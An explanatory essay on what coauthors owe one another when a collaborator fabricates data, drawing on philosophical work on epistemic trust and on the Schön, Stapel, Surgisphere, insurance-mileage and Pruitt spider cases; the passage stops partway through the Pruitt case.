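# Who must check what when trusted collaborators pass on fabricated results

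## What does each person in a collaboration vouch for?

Most scientific results come from groups that divide the work. One person takes the measurements, another runs the statistics, someone else writes the article, and each normally accepts what the others hand over without repeating it. Teams have also grown. Helgesson and Eriksson (2017), in *Responsibility for scientific misconduct in collaborative papers*, cite counts showing that the number of authors per paper in *The Lancet* tripled between the 1950s and 2001, and that articles and letters in *Nature* had four times as many authors in 2007 as in 1950.

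When a member of a collaboration makes up data, honest colleagues usually add their own work to the false result and sign their names to it. Universities, journals and government agencies then have to decide how much those colleagues should have noticed.

### The chain

Suppose a hospital team wants to know whether a drug lowers the level of a protein in the blood. A technician measures the protein in samples from 200 patients, and a data manager enters the readings in a file. A statistician compares treated with untreated patients, a junior doctor drafts the article, and the professor who heads the group approves it. The journal sends it to a referee, an outside expert who advises on whether to publish. Months later, a doctor in another city reads the article and changes a prescription.

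These people form a chain, and each link is a person who receives a result and passes it on. The technician, who first produced the data, is the originator. The raw data are the machine's readings before anyone has cleaned, selected or plotted them.

| Link | Can see | Cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Technician | The tubes, the machine and its readings | What colleagues later do with the numbers |
| Data manager | The readings as the technician delivers them, with any gaps or impossible values | Whether a plausible reading came from a tube at all |
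| Statistician | The whole file, including odd patterns across patients | Whether a row belongs to a real patient; which rows someone removed earlier |
| Drafting author | Tables, graphs and the statistician's explanation of them | Choices in the analysis that the statistician did not mention |
| Senior author | The draft, and whatever came up in meetings | Any earlier record that the senior author never asks for |
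| Referee | The manuscript and any data the authors attach | The laboratory and its notebooks |
| Reader | The published article | Almost everything that came before it |

As a result is passed along, each person sees less of how it was produced, but their ability to check it does not shrink at the same rate. Frost-Arnold (2008), in *The Epistemological Importance of Trust in Science*, observes that senior scientists frequently depend on graduate students and junior colleagues for much of their data. The professor is far removed from the blood samples but could still ask to see the machine's printouts. The referee could ask too, but would be much less likely to get them. Checking also requires provenance, a record of where a result came from and who handled it, and a file of numbers has very little of that unless somebody attaches it.

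Each person vouches for something narrower than the article's conclusion. The technician vouches that the readings came from the samples. The statistician vouches that, if the data file is right, treated patients had lower levels of the protein. The junior doctor vouches that, if the analysis is right, the text matches the tables. The published article leaves out these conditions and states that the drug lowers the protein.

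### Fabrication, falsification and honest error

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) oversees most federal funding of American medical research. Its misconduct rule, *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024), defines fabrication as "making up data or results and recording or reporting them." The word also fits an invented source, such as a reference to an article that nobody wrote. Falsification means manipulating materials, equipment or processes, or changing or omitting data, so that the record misrepresents the research. Under the rule, research misconduct consists of fabrication, falsification and plagiarism.

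In the blood study, a technician who writes down readings for thirty patients whose samples never arrived has fabricated data. A statistician who quietly deletes the twelve patients who spoil the trend has falsified data. A data manager who types 14 for 41 has made an honest error, which HHS excludes from misconduct along with differences of opinion. The error differs from the other two in the person's state of mind, not in the size of the damage, since one misaligned column can mislead readers more than readings invented for thirty patients. HHS proposed a formal definition of honest error in 2023 but dropped it after commenters objected that it made nothing clearer, so investigating committees still have to decide case by case what counts. Colleagues who receive the data later have a harder time telling the difference than the committee does, because an invented number, an altered one and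 a mistyped one can look exactly alike in a spreadsheet.

### How a misconduct inquiry works

A misconduct case usually begins at the university or hospital where the research took place, though HHS can also open one itself. Anyone may make an allegation, in any form. The institution first assesses whether the allegation describes misconduct and is credible and specific enough to follow up. It must promptly secure the notebooks, files and other records, and it gathers preliminary facts in a stage called the inquiry, normally within 90 days. If the facts warrant it, the institution then conducts a full investigation with transcribed interviews, and one of its designated officials makes the final decision. The institution must prove the charge by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that it is more likely true than not. It must also show that the act departed significantly from accepted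 practice in the field and was committed intentionally, knowingly or recklessly (roughly, with indifference to a known risk). If any of these is not proven, there is no finding of misconduct, even if the data are wrong. HHS's Office of Research Integrity (ORI) reviews the institution's record and can make its own findings and propose penalties, which the researcher may contest before an administrative law judge. These procedures have applied to all institutions since January 1, 2026 (ORI, 2026), though allegations received earlier generally fall under the 2005 version.

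A research misconduct proceeding judges named individuals, and the institution must decide whom to name. HHS's 2023 draft rule listed types of researchers whom institutions should consider as additional respondents (the accused). Commenters found the list confusing and feared it would harm the people on it, and HHS removed it. Institutions can still add a coauthor to a case in progress. But a finding against the technician does not by itself settle whether the statistician or the professor should have noticed anything.

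### Three senses of "responsible"

Arguments about those colleagues tend to go wrong because the word "responsible" has several meanings. Helgesson and Eriksson distinguish these meanings, and one of their examples is a person whose job is to analyse blood samples.

The technician who invented thirty readings had task responsibility for analysing the samples, meaning a duty that came with the role. The statistician's task was to compare the two groups of patients, and the statistician did this correctly. On these facts, only the technician is blameworthy, meaning at fault for the wrong. The statistician's work did help bring about the false conclusion, which Helgesson and Eriksson call causal responsibility, but a person can contribute to a bad outcome without being at fault for it. If the professor promised the journal to answer for the whole article, the professor has accountability. When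 the fraud comes out, the professor must explain it, correct the record and perhaps withdraw the article, whether or not the professor did anything wrong.

Helgesson and Eriksson describe this last contrast as one between being responsible and being held responsible. A convention, contract or law can settle who will be held responsible, but deciding whose fault it was takes moral argument about what each person did and knew.

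In this story, the blame can change even if everyone's tasks stay the same. If a freezer had failed and the technician had reported the loss of thirty samples, the task would have gone unfinished and nobody would be at fault. If the professor had noticed that thirty patients joined the study in a week when the clinic was closed, and had done nothing, the professor would share the blame. Helgesson and Eriksson would not hold a coauthor who noticed nothing responsible, but some research codes would.

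### Why collaborators cannot check one another

Whether the statistician was wrong to accept the file depends on whether it was reasonable to do so. The philosopher John Hardwig made the best-known argument that it often is.

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, considers a case where A has evidence for a claim and B has none, but B has good reasons to think that A has carried out the inquiry needed to get it. Hardwig holds that B's belief in the claim is then rational, although B's reasons are of an odd kind. They support the view that A knows what A is talking about, but learning that A has evidence doesn't make the case for the claim any stronger. A chain of people who each defer to the one before is unsound unless it ends with somebody who has the evidence.

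Hardwig uses a particle physics experiment to show why B often can't go and get the evidence instead. The article, published in 1983 with 99 authors, concerned short-lived charmed particles that physicists at the Stanford Linear Accelerator produced by firing a beam of light at hydrogen. William Bugg, one of the authors, described the work to Hardwig. Building and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years. Some 50 physicists then spent perhaps another 50 person-years collecting data. The team split into five geographic groups to analyse more than two million photographs, measured 300,000 interesting events, and found 47 that showed charm. Of these, 37 survived the final tests, and the authors used them to calculate the article's main figure. One of the five groups spent about 60 person-years on roughly a third of the analysis. Hardwig writes that many of the authors would "not even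 know how a given number in the article was arrived at."

Time was only part of the obstacle. All 99 authors were experimentalists, and none could have revised the theory if the result called for it. Most theorists could not have run the experiment, and neither group could have designed and built the equipment. Repeating the work would also have been pointless, because Bugg expected a better technique to replace it within three years. Still, a few of the authors closest to the data wrote a draft, and the team met to argue over the methods of analysis. Such a meeting can expose a bad method but is much less likely to expose an invented measurement, because everyone is reasoning from the same numbers.

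Hardwig describes a simplified collaboration in which A knows one fact, *m*, and B knows another, *n*. C knows that A knows *m*, and that if *m* is true then *o* is true. D knows that B knows *n*, that C knows *o*, and that *n* and *o* together imply *p*. E knows only that D knows *p*. Nobody has all the evidence for *p*. Hardwig concludes that either people can know things "vicariously", without having the evidence, or the group knows *p* and no single member does. If A made up *m*, C's inference from *m* to *o* and D's from *n* and *o* to *p* are still valid, so everyone after A can do their own job properly and still pass on a conclusion that has lost its support.

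So B needs grounds for believing in A as well as in A's results. Hardwig took this up in a second paper, "The Role of Trust in Knowledge" (1991), which Rolin (2014) summarises in *Susann Wagenknecht's "Facing the Incompleteness of Epistemic Trust"*. In Hardwig's account, accepting a colleague's word means trusting their moral character, chiefly their honesty, and what he calls their epistemic character, which includes competence, conscientiousness and a realistic sense of their own limits. He thought such trust was at least partly "blind".

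Competence and care protect against honest error, and honesty protects against fabrication. The philosopher Susann Wagenknecht, who studied two research groups at work, found that scientists question one another, sometimes watch one another work, and compare what they hear with what they already know. Rolin accepts that scientists check competence in these ways, but she argues that they assume honesty by default, because evidence about character is always incomplete and it is morally wrong to doubt a colleague without a reason. If she is right, the everyday checks in a laboratory are aimed mostly at mistakes and are weakest against fabrication.

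### Relying without trusting

The philosopher of science Edouard Machery argues in *Science Without Trust* (2025) that collaboration doesn't need trust. He defines trusting a colleague as acting on the assumption that the colleague has good reasons for what he or she reports. To rely on a colleague is to assume only that the colleague can report on the basis of good reasons and is trying to. A baseball manager relies on hitters in this way, knowing that even the best of them miss more often than they hit. A lost hiker may follow a stranger's uncertain directions and ask again at the next chance. Machery suggests that scientists could likewise act on each other's results while suspending judgement about whether they are sound, and he offers the slogan "Rely on, and verify." He quotes a senior scientist who stopped reviewing a postdoctoral researcher's original data after his first exciting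 results, and later discovered that he had been making up data.

This is a good account of what that scientist should have done differently, but it is a weaker answer to Hardwig. Reliance still assumes that the colleague is trying to report on good grounds, which a fabricator is not. Machery asks for genuine indicators of a colleague's intentions, but Rolin thinks such evidence will always be incomplete. Machery's examples also make verification look easy. The manager sees whether the ball was hit, and the hiker loses a minute by asking someone else. A statistician with a file of 200 readings sees no such outcome and may have to go back to the samples to check them. *In Trust We Trust* (Levy 2022) draws the opposite lesson from two academic deceptions, arguing that scholars cannot deliberately reduce their trust in such settings without risking its destruction, and should count on their wider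 networks to filter out deception. That leaves much of the checking to referees and readers, who see less of the work than a close colleague does.

Machery is right that accepting a result does not rule out checking it, but his slogan sets no limit on how much to check, and there has to be a limit. Helgesson and Eriksson point out that the head of a large project often lacks the expertise to verify the specialists' work, which is why the project needed specialists. Even if a leader could check every detail, doing so would take so much work that most collaboration would stop being worthwhile. Helgesson and Eriksson would have collaborators act on warning signs instead, such as results that look a bit too good to be true. But a warning sign helps only someone in a position to see it, and the statistician, the professor and the referee each look at something different. So what must each of them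 still check?

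## How did fabricated results get past close colleagues?

Two inquiries give unusually full answers because the investigators questioned the coauthors as well as the culprit. One concerned Jan Hendrik Schön, a physicist at Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telecommunications company Lucent, and the other concerned Diederik Stapel, a Dutch social psychologist. Both men worked with many capable people, but almost nobody else handled the data before they had finished the graph or file.

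### Schön's unwitnessed experiments

Schön and his collaborators produced a research paper every eight days on average between 1998 and the summer of 2001 (Goodstein 2002, *In the Matter of J. Hendrik Schon*). The papers described remarkable carbon-based materials, including some that became superconductors, which carry current without resistance, and others that worked as lasers or single-molecule transistors. Many of the experiments depended on a film of aluminium oxide that could withstand a very strong electric field. Schön made these films on a machine in his former PhD laboratory at the University of Konstanz in Germany, and other groups could not make films as strong.

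In the spring of 2002, physicists inside and outside Bell Labs pointed out that figures in different papers looked suspiciously alike. Management asked Malcolm Beasley of Stanford University to lead a committee of five. In *Report of the Investigation Committee on the Possibility of Scientific Misconduct*, Beasley, Datta and colleagues (2002) describe gathering allegations about 25 papers with 20 coauthors and choosing 24 allegations to examine in detail. Bell Labs had no misconduct policy, so the committee used the federal standard of proof, a preponderance of the evidence. It sent questionnaires to all the coauthors and interviewed Schön and his three main collaborators, Zhenan Bao, Bertram Batlogg and Christian Kloc.

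Other people supplied the starting materials, but with minor exceptions Schön made the devices, measured them and processed the data alone. No colleague witnessed any of the most significant results. He did not keep proper laboratory records, and he deleted almost all the raw data, reportedly because his old computer was short of memory. No working device survived, and the machine in Konstanz no longer made films of the necessary quality. The committee therefore had no direct way to confirm or refute what Schön claimed to have seen.

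Electronic drafts of many papers still contained the processed data that Schön had plotted, and the committee checked the data for three signs of fabrication or falsification.

One sign of fabrication was that the same data appeared under different labels. Physics Today's *Investigation Finds that One Lucent Physicist Engaged in Scientific Misconduct* (2002) gives an example from a paper on polythiophene, a plastic that Schön said he had made superconducting. Two curves were supposed to show the plastic's resistance at two densities of electric charge. Except at one point, one curve was the other multiplied by 3.96. Real measurements contain random noise, so two separate runs would never match point for point. Schön agreed that the data were not valid but could not explain where they came from.

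The committee also looked for data too precise to have come from a real experiment. In a widely circulated manuscript, Schön reported the field strengths at which his films broke down. The values followed a bell curve so closely that he would have needed about 5,000 measurements to get them, and physicists expected a differently shaped curve.

The last sign was a conflict with known physics. In a paper on carbon-60, the resistance fell far more sharply than it should in such a thin conducting layer. Part of the curve came from a mathematical formula. Schön admitted to a similar substitution elsewhere and told the committee, "I felt that a smoother curve would look much better." He still maintained that he had observed the effects.

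Duplicated noise is much stronger evidence of fabrication than surprising physics, since a real discovery can contradict expectations too. The main innocent explanation for duplicated noise is that someone mixed up files, which Schön said had happened in some of the cases. Beasley and colleagues replied that he had made this mistake too often, and that at the very least he had shown "reckless disregard" for the data. They found misconduct in 16 of the 24 allegations. Six others were troubling but lacked compelling evidence, and two had no clear connection to a publication. Bell Labs fired Schön immediately.

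### Misconduct and professional responsibility

The committee cleared every coauthor of misconduct and found no evidence that any coauthor's laboratory practices fell outside what their field accepted. It then asked whether the coauthors had met their professional responsibility to ensure that the data and claims were valid. Misconduct would have required a culpable part in the fabrication, but a coauthor who knew nothing about it could still have failed in this responsibility by signing papers without examining them closely enough.

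The committee found no widely accepted standard for judging coauthors' responsibility. Germany's main research funding agency made all authors jointly responsible for a paper's content, but the physicist W. F. Brinkman agreed with the committee that this rule was unworkable, because in physics a coauthor may have contributed only a crystal. Beasley and colleagues therefore drew up a minimal set of working principles. They held that coauthors implicitly endorse the validity of the work, and that the trust that collaboration requires must be balanced against each researcher's responsibility for the truth of the results. They rejected the idea that every coauthor is responsible for everything in a paper, and held that each person's responsibility depends on their expertise, seniority and level of participation.

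Under these principles, someone like Kloc has little responsibility. He prepared very pure crystals for groups around the world and told Physics Today that he couldn't possibly watch each group make its measurements. Batlogg has more, since he led Schön's research group and put his name to many of the papers. The committee accepted that Batlogg acted properly once people had brought him explicit concerns. But it questioned whether he had been critical enough before then, and whether he should have insisted on exceptional proof for such extraordinary results. It said it was not qualified to decide without a broader consensus on collaborators' responsibilities.

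The committee used its improvised principles to conclude that the other coauthors had mostly met their responsibilities, but it would not use them to condemn Batlogg. This is uneven but defensible, since it would have been unfair to fault him under a standard that nobody had written down when he did the work.

Batlogg's account changed somewhat. In an appendix to the committee's report, he wrote that he had asked Schön probing questions and received satisfactory answers. After the report came out, he told Farrar (*Co-authors should play greater role in ensuring validity of research*, 2002) that he had "placed too much trust in my highly talented collaborator" and had not scrutinised him adequately. He also told reporters that he had asked for more data and experimental details at the time, but that this had not been enough.

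These requests all went to Schön. Someone who invents a measurement can also invent the details of how he made it, so asking him more questions is not an independent check. John Singleton, a physicist at Oxford, told Farrar that he would have been in the laboratory that same night doing the experiments if a junior researcher of his had got such novel results. Other physicists wondered why Batlogg had never gone to Konstanz, where he could have seen for himself whether the effect appeared.

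### Stapel's finished files

Stapel became a professor at the University of Groningen in 2000, moved to Tilburg University in 2006 and became dean of his faculty there in 2010. In August 2011 three young researchers in his department, who had been watching his work for months, told the department head that they suspected him of falsifying data. Tilburg, Groningen and the University of Amsterdam, where he had started his career, each appointed a committee. In their joint report, *Falende wetenschap* ("failing science", 2012), the Levelt, Noort and Drenth Committees established fraud, by which they meant both fabrication and falsification, in 55 publications and in chapters of ten PhD dissertations that Stapel had supervised. They also found strong statistical indications of fraud in ten older articles, but could not obtain the original data.

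In Tilburg, the work usually began normally, with Stapel and a student or colleague developing a theory together and planning an experiment in detail. The partner prepared the questionnaires, pictures and sweets for the participants and, at Stapel's request, often wrote out a table of the expected results. Stapel then said that he would run the experiment with paid assistants at schools where he had good contacts. Instead, he took the materials away in his car, threw them into a container, and made up the answers at his computer with a blank questionnaire. A few weeks later the partner received a complete data file, or sometimes just the finished tables, and could start writing.

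Some of the studies had real participants. A student assistant typed in their answers and sent the file to Stapel, who altered it before passing it to the PhD student. The committees obtained both versions of some of these files and could see what he had changed. He also offered colleagues old datasets that fit their research.

Most of Stapel's collaborators saw no reason to object. PhD students in Groningen regarded help with data entry as a luxury that saved them a lot of time. In Tilburg, Stapel taught the department's research ethics course, and many of his students considered him a personal friend.

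Stapel was less friendly to people who asked questions. When one student repeatedly requested the raw data, he accused the student of "calling his capacities and experience as a renowned professor into question", according to Times Higher Education's *Black hole at heart of star's collapse* (2011). When a master's student found suspicious patterns in some data, he told her to just write up the results and show that she could finish things if she wanted a job there. He told a PhD student to throw away boxes of completed questionnaires that she was supposed to keep for five years, adding that anyone who wanted to commit fraud would manage it anyway.

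The Levelt, Noort and Drenth Committees learned that, before the three whistleblowers came forward, three other young researchers in Tilburg had told faculty administrators about irregularities in Stapel's data, and two professors had thought his data too good to be true. Nobody followed up. Tilburg's confidential adviser on research integrity was the Rector, one of the most powerful people in the university, although under national rules no board member should have had that role. Groningen later appointed four confidential advisers, according to the University of Groningen's *Stapel fraud case a catalyst for integrity discussion* (2012).

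A PhD student in Groningen took doubts about the data to one of Stapel's close colleagues. The doubts went no further, because such a serious accusation seemed to need strong evidence. But Stapel controlled most of the evidence, so a colleague who waited for proof before asking to see the data was unlikely ever to find any.

### Who else was at fault?

The committees found no indication that any coauthor had knowingly helped Stapel. They also had to consider whether the fraud should affect the PhD students' degrees. The test was whether a student had known that the data were invented or was guilty of *culpa*, meaning culpable ignorance. The committees decided that no student met either condition, because Stapel had deceived the students skilfully and they had learned to do research in an environment with bad habits. All of them kept their degrees.

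The Levelt, Noort and Drenth Committees expected more of postdoctoral researchers and staff, whose job included teaching students to be critical. They concluded that some coauthors should have been more critical themselves, for example where copied data produced visible repetitions in the published tables. The Tilburg committee also confidentially gave the Rector the names of a few people who had seriously violated scientific norms in other ways.

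The committees criticized the research culture most harshly. Stapel and his coauthors had often repeated an experiment until it worked and then reported only the successful attempt. They had left out individual participants or whole groups who spoiled the result. One paper listed several test results as statistically significant when the values were far too small for that, and a coauthor was surprised to hear that this made no sense. Several coauthors defended such practices by saying that they had learned them on the job and that everyone they knew worked the same way. The committees thought this carelessness partly explained why the fraud lasted so long. This is plausible, because invented results that look too neat are harder to notice when colleagues routinely tidy up real ones.

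Beasley's committee had credited the coauthors with following the accepted practices of their fields. The Dutch committees decided that accepted practice was part of the problem. Judging people by the customs of their field is fairer to them, but it gives no grounds for criticising a field in which nobody checks anything. The Dutch committees partly avoided this trade-off by criticising the culture and leaving the students' degrees alone.

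Many social psychologists thought this criticism went too far. The committees had written that they could make no statement about social psychology as a whole, since Stapel's publications were not a random sample of the field, but a few pages later they described aspects of the discipline as unfortunate or even incorrect. Wolfgang Stroebe, in *The Levelt critique of social psychology is "sloppy science"*, called such remarks slanderous. He and two colleagues had analysed 40 major fraud cases, few of them in psychology, and found that reviewers hardly ever discovered the fraud. In one medical article, a family tree included a 17-year-old father with children aged 8, 7, 5 and 4. Stroebe pointed out that nobody had called medicine a sloppy science because of this article, or physics because of Schön's fraud. He also accused the committees of hindsight bias, because they already knew that most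 of the work was fraudulent, while the reviewers had seen one paper at a time from a star with an unblemished reputation.

Willem Levelt and the other two chairs, Pieter Drenth and Ed Noort, replied in *The Psychologist*. They conceded that a comparison with other sciences would very probably have shown that social psychology was not unique, but said that this was outside their remit. They also repeated the facts that had troubled them. Stapel's 137 publications had involved 70 coauthors and many journal reviewers, and 18 committees had examined his PhD students. Almost none of these people had noticed anything wrong, even where the carelessness was obvious in print. The young whistleblowers had shown that the fraud could be detected.

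Stroebe was right that the committees had no basis for singling out one discipline. His point about hindsight is a good defence of a reviewer who read one paper and never saw the data, but a weaker defence of coauthors who had the files. It does not excuse missing an impossible statistic, which is wrong no matter who reports it. The whistleblowers also raised their concerns without a confession to guide them.

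### What could a colleague have asked for?

Some useful checks would have taken very little time. The costs below are rough estimates.

| Case | Request or check | Cost | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schön | Ask for the raw data behind one figure | An email and some awkwardness | Few or no files |
| Schön | Watch one major experiment in Konstanz | A few days of travel | A first-hand view of whether the effect appeared |
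| Schön | Compare the plotted numbers of similar curves | An hour or so, with an electronic draft | Duplicated noise |
| Stapel | Telephone a school where he said a study took place | A few minutes | No study |
| Stapel | Ask for the completed questionnaires | Stapel's displeasure | No questionnaires, or answers that did not match the file |
| Stapel | Count the unanswered questions in the file | A few minutes | Suspiciously few, or none |
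| Stapel | Sort two data files by their scores and compare them | An hour or so | Copied rows |

Batlogg was senior to Schön, so checking Schön's results would mainly have taken time and perhaps caused some embarrassment. A PhD student who telephoned one of Stapel's schools would have been going behind the back of the person who controlled their career. Other professors in the department could have made the same call with much less risk. The Dutch committees remarked that the three whistleblowers had shown more courage than the professors.

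One visit to Konstanz to check a result that could have won a Nobel Prize would hardly have destroyed collaboration, although Goodstein, like Helgesson and Eriksson, warns that too much checking would.

The table makes some of the checks look more obvious than they were. Nobody divides one curve by another to check whether the ratio is always 3.96 unless they already suspect something. The copied rows in Stapel's files usually couldn't be seen until the statisticians sorted participants by score instead of by number. It would be unreasonable to blame a coauthor for missing either.

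Other signs were visible at the time, and colleagues explained them away. One was the size of Stapel's effects. Students in Tilburg found that, in recent issues of leading journals in his field, experimental treatments accounted on average for 22% of the variation in people's scores. In several of Stapel's papers the figure was 85% or even 95%. His colleagues said his data were too good to be true, but Times Higher Education reports that they meant it as a compliment. Researchers who failed to repeat his experiments assumed that they lacked his skill. In Schön's field, a failure to repeat a result also proved little, because so much depended on the individual sample. Bell Labs managers heard about problems with his work in the autumn of 2001 and attributed them to sloppiness and poor record-keeping. According to Brinkman, most physicists who doubted the results thought the authors might be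 wrong and did not suspect fraud.

Sole custody of the data was easier to recognise, and doing so required no statistics. Before submitting a paper, any of Schön's coauthors could have asked who else had seen the effect. Many honest scientists work alone, so sole custody is poor evidence that a particular colleague is cheating. It is still a warning sign, because everyone who later relies on the data depends on one person's word. The particle physicists in Hardwig's example also relied heavily on one another, but none of them controlled the data alone.

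Colleagues can also deal with sole custody by always having a second person present for the team's most important measurements. This doesn't single anyone out for doubt, so Rolin's moral objection to unfounded doubt does not apply.

Record-keeping rules help less than they seem to. After the Schön case, Bell Labs required its researchers to archive their computer files and to post manuscripts internally for comment. With that rule in place, someone might have discovered much earlier that Schön's raw data were missing. It would have been less useful against Stapel, who could have archived his invented files like any others. To catch him, a colleague would have had to compare a file with something Stapel had not made, such as the original questionnaires, or ask a school whether he had ever been there.

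## What does a collaborator owe when the data arrive as a finished file?

Schön and Stapel deceived people who saw them regularly. But many analysts have never visited the place where their data came from. They receive a spreadsheet from a company or a laboratory in another city and have only the numbers to judge by. Sometimes coauthors don't even get the numbers, as apparently happened in 2020 with a study that interrupted drug trials in several countries.

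### Surgisphere's hospital database

On May 22, 2020, *The Lancet* published a study of 96,032 hospitalized COVID-19 patients on six continents. It linked hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine, two malaria drugs that many doctors were trying against the virus, to about 30% more deaths. The data belonged to Surgisphere, an American company whose founder, Sapan Desai, was one of the four authors. Surgisphere had supposedly compiled them from hospitals' health records, supply-chain databases and financial records. The World Health Organization paused recruitment for the hydroxychloroquine part of its trial, and the British regulator asked for a similar pause.

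Outside researchers had only the article and its appendix, but these were enough to raise doubts. *Concerns regarding the statistical analysis and data integrity* (Watson and colleagues, 2020), an open letter to the authors and the journal's editor, listed ten problems. The article reported more deaths in five Australian hospitals than the whole country had recorded over the same period. It implied that hospitals linked to Surgisphere had treated nearly 25% of Africa's COVID-19 cases and seen 40% of its deaths, and that they had equipment that could record brief disturbances of the heartbeat. In Australia, 49 patients had supposedly received chloroquine and 50 hydroxychloroquine, although doctors there need special authorisation to give chloroquine. Patients' characteristics, treatments and outcomes also varied surprisingly little between continents.

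Some of this could have been honest error. Surgisphere said it had put one Asian hospital in the Australian group. The authors replaced an appendix table that they said came from a preliminary analysis. That analysis had matched and weighted the patients, which might explain why the continents looked so similar. But James Watson, the Oxford statistician who was the letter's contact, told The BMJ that the correction dealt with only one of the ten concerns.

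The most direct check was to ask hospitals instead of Surgisphere. Joshua Davis, who headed the Australasian Society for Infectious Diseases, contacted the big Australian hospitals. None had heard of the company or given it data, Watson said in an interview in Menzies School of Health Research's *Major research papers retracted over data controversy*.

Mandeep Mehra, the lead author, had told the critics that agreements with governments and hospitals prevented him from sharing the data. With Desai's consent, he, Ruschitzka and Patel then commissioned an independent review. Mehra, Ruschitzka and Patel (2020) reported in *Retraction—Hydroxychloroquine or chloroquine with or without a macrolide for treatment of COVID-19* that Surgisphere refused to give the reviewers the full dataset, its client contracts or its audit report. The three withdrew the article 13 days after it appeared.

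A second paper, which used Surgisphere data to study heart disease and COVID-19 deaths, was retracted the same day. *The New England Journal of Medicine* had published it on May 1. In *Retraction*, their letter to that journal, Mehra, Desai and colleagues (2020) admitted that not all the authors had been able to see the raw data. The Hospitalist reports that the academic coauthors on both papers appear to have had no access. The authors withdrew the papers because they could not show that the data were real, so neither retraction was a finding of fabrication.

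Mehra and his academic colleagues did not have the rows of data, so they could not have sorted them. But they could have compared their own Australian total with the government's and telephoned a hospital. Relying on a company's analysis is not always wrong, but they put their names to a claim about 96,032 patients without, it seems, any evidence from outside the company that those patients existed.

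### The insurance mileage file

In 2012 Lisa Shu, Nina Mazar, Francesca Gino, Dan Ariely and Max Bazerman reported that people fill in forms more honestly if they sign an honesty pledge at the top instead of the bottom. One of their three studies was a field experiment with 13,488 customers of a car insurer. The customers wrote down their cars' current odometer readings, and the researchers subtracted earlier readings from the company's files. Customers who signed at the top seemed to have driven about 2,400 miles (10.3%) more than those who signed at the bottom. The higher mileage suggested honesty, since drivers may understate their mileage to get a cheaper policy.

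Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson, the behavioural scientists who write the blog Data Colada, traced the file's path in 2021. Ariely was the only author in touch with the insurer, which their post *Clusterfake* (2023) identifies as The Hartford. On February 16, 2011, he emailed Mazar a spreadsheet. She noticed that a formula was missing from the last two rows, and that the effect ran in the wrong direction, with customers who signed at the top reporting fewer miles. Ariely replied that he had accidentally switched the labels of the two groups while making them more descriptive, and told her to swap them back, which she did.

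Mazar was right to ask, and people do mix up labels. But she asked the person who had sent the file, just as Batlogg had asked Schön, and his answer reversed the result of the experiment. The insurer could have confirmed which customers had signed which form. Only Ariely had a contact there, so she would have had to ask him for the contact's details. That is awkward but not unreasonable when so much depends on the answer.

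Another warning sign in the file was a large difference between the two groups before the experiment started. Random assignment should have made them similar, but their earlier odometer readings differed by about 15,000 miles, six times the reported effect. The five authors and two colleagues noticed this in 2020, when they published a paper reporting that the original laboratory results had failed to replicate. They suggested that the random assignment might have gone wrong, and they posted the file online. A group of anonymous researchers downloaded it and reported what they found to Data Colada.

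Most drivers cover a moderate distance, and a few drive very little or a great deal. In this file, every distance between 0 and 50,000 miles was about equally common. An even spread of the 13,488 customers would put about 1,349 in each 5,000-mile band. There were 1,313 in the band from 40,000 to 45,000 miles and 1,339 in the next, and the file listed none above 50,000. A spreadsheet function that picks random numbers between 0 and 50,000 would produce this pattern, and Data Colada could think of no plausible innocent explanation.

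The final digits also suggested fabrication. People often round odometer readings when they write them down, and the earlier readings included many multiples of 100 and 1,000. Among the new readings, such numbers were no more common than any others.

The earlier readings for each customer's first car were in two fonts, 6,744 in Calibri and 6,744 in Cambria. The fonts separated the apparent originals from the apparent copies, though two fonts alone prove nothing, since merging two spreadsheets can produce them. Each of the 22 Calibri customers with four cars closely matched a Cambria customer whose mileage was higher for every car, but by less than 1,000 miles. Only the Calibri readings included round numbers. Someone had apparently doubled the dataset by copying the rows and adding a small random number to each mileage. Data Colada ran a million simulations on assumptions that favoured coincidence,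 and none produced two groups as similar as these.

This is overwhelming evidence of fabrication, but it does not identify the fabricator. In 2021 Data Colada left open whether it was Ariely, someone in his laboratory, or someone at the insurance company. The file's properties listed Ariely as its creator and, in the version he sent to Mazar, as the last person to modify it. They would be the same if he had innocently pasted the company's numbers into a new spreadsheet and relabelled the groups.

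*An Unsettling Hint at How Much Fraud Could Exist in Science*, a 2023 article in The Atlantic, reports that Ariely has denied fabricating the data. According to Carrier Management, an insurance trade publication, he blamed the insurer for giving him bad data, and all the authors accepted that someone had manipulated the data. In a statement quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy, one coauthor said that he, Shu and Gino had asked the journal in July 2021 to retract the paper. In 2023 Data Colada still did not know for sure who was responsible, though it ruled out Ariely's four coauthors.

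### Pruitt's spiders

Kate Laskowski was finishing her PhD when she proposed an experiment to Jonathan Pruitt, a more established biologist who kept social spiders. She wanted to know whether spiders that live with the same companions develop more consistent personalities. Pruitt's laboratory left some colonies alone and mixed up others, then repeatedly measured each spider's "boldness", the time the spider took to start moving again after a scare. He emailed her the data in 2013, and the results clearly supported her hypothesis.

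Laskowski had first checked the data for problems. In *What to do when you don't trust your data anymore* (2020), she describes looking for missing values and typing errors, following a published protocol and plotting the data in several ways. The only oddity was an excess of values at 600 seconds, which she expected because the trials stopped after ten minutes. These checks are good at finding honest mistakes, which tend to leave gaps and strange values. Copied data have neither, and a histogram does not show which spider each value came from.

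Other people had doubts before Laskowski did. After one of her conference talks, the evolutionary biologist Lena Grinsted pressed her about the methods. Laskowski answered that "Jonathan collected all the data", and Grinsted backed off, according to The Walrus. Jonathan Pruitt told Laskowski to ignore the questions. Her answer to Grinsted was accurate, but it also meant that she could not vouch for the measurements.

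In 2019 Niels Dingemanse and three other ecologists examined the public data from a later paper by Laskowski, Pruitt and Pierre-Olivier Montiglio. They simulated the experiment and could not reproduce the number of repeated values by natural means (Pennisi, 2020). Dingemanse then approached Laskowski. The laboratory had supposedly timed the spiders to a hundredth of a second, but many of them had identical times.

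Pruitt quickly explained that his team had watched several spiders at once and given the same score to any that moved at about the same moment. Laskowski reasoned that, if this were true, matching values should be in the same column, because the spiders would have shared a score in the same trial. Instead, she found identical times for the same spider before and after a treatment that lasted weeks. Whole sequences of numbers also recurred in different spiders. Of 3,480 observations, only 944 were unique values.

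She then opened the original file from the first paper and clicked on its second sheet, which she expected to be blank. It contained the data for the mixed colonies with rows and columns swapped, which let her see large repeated blocks. She had never noticed this sheet because she had converted the file to a format that keeps only the first one. Most of the repeats were in the groups that had produced the exciting result, and when she removed the repeats, the result disappeared.

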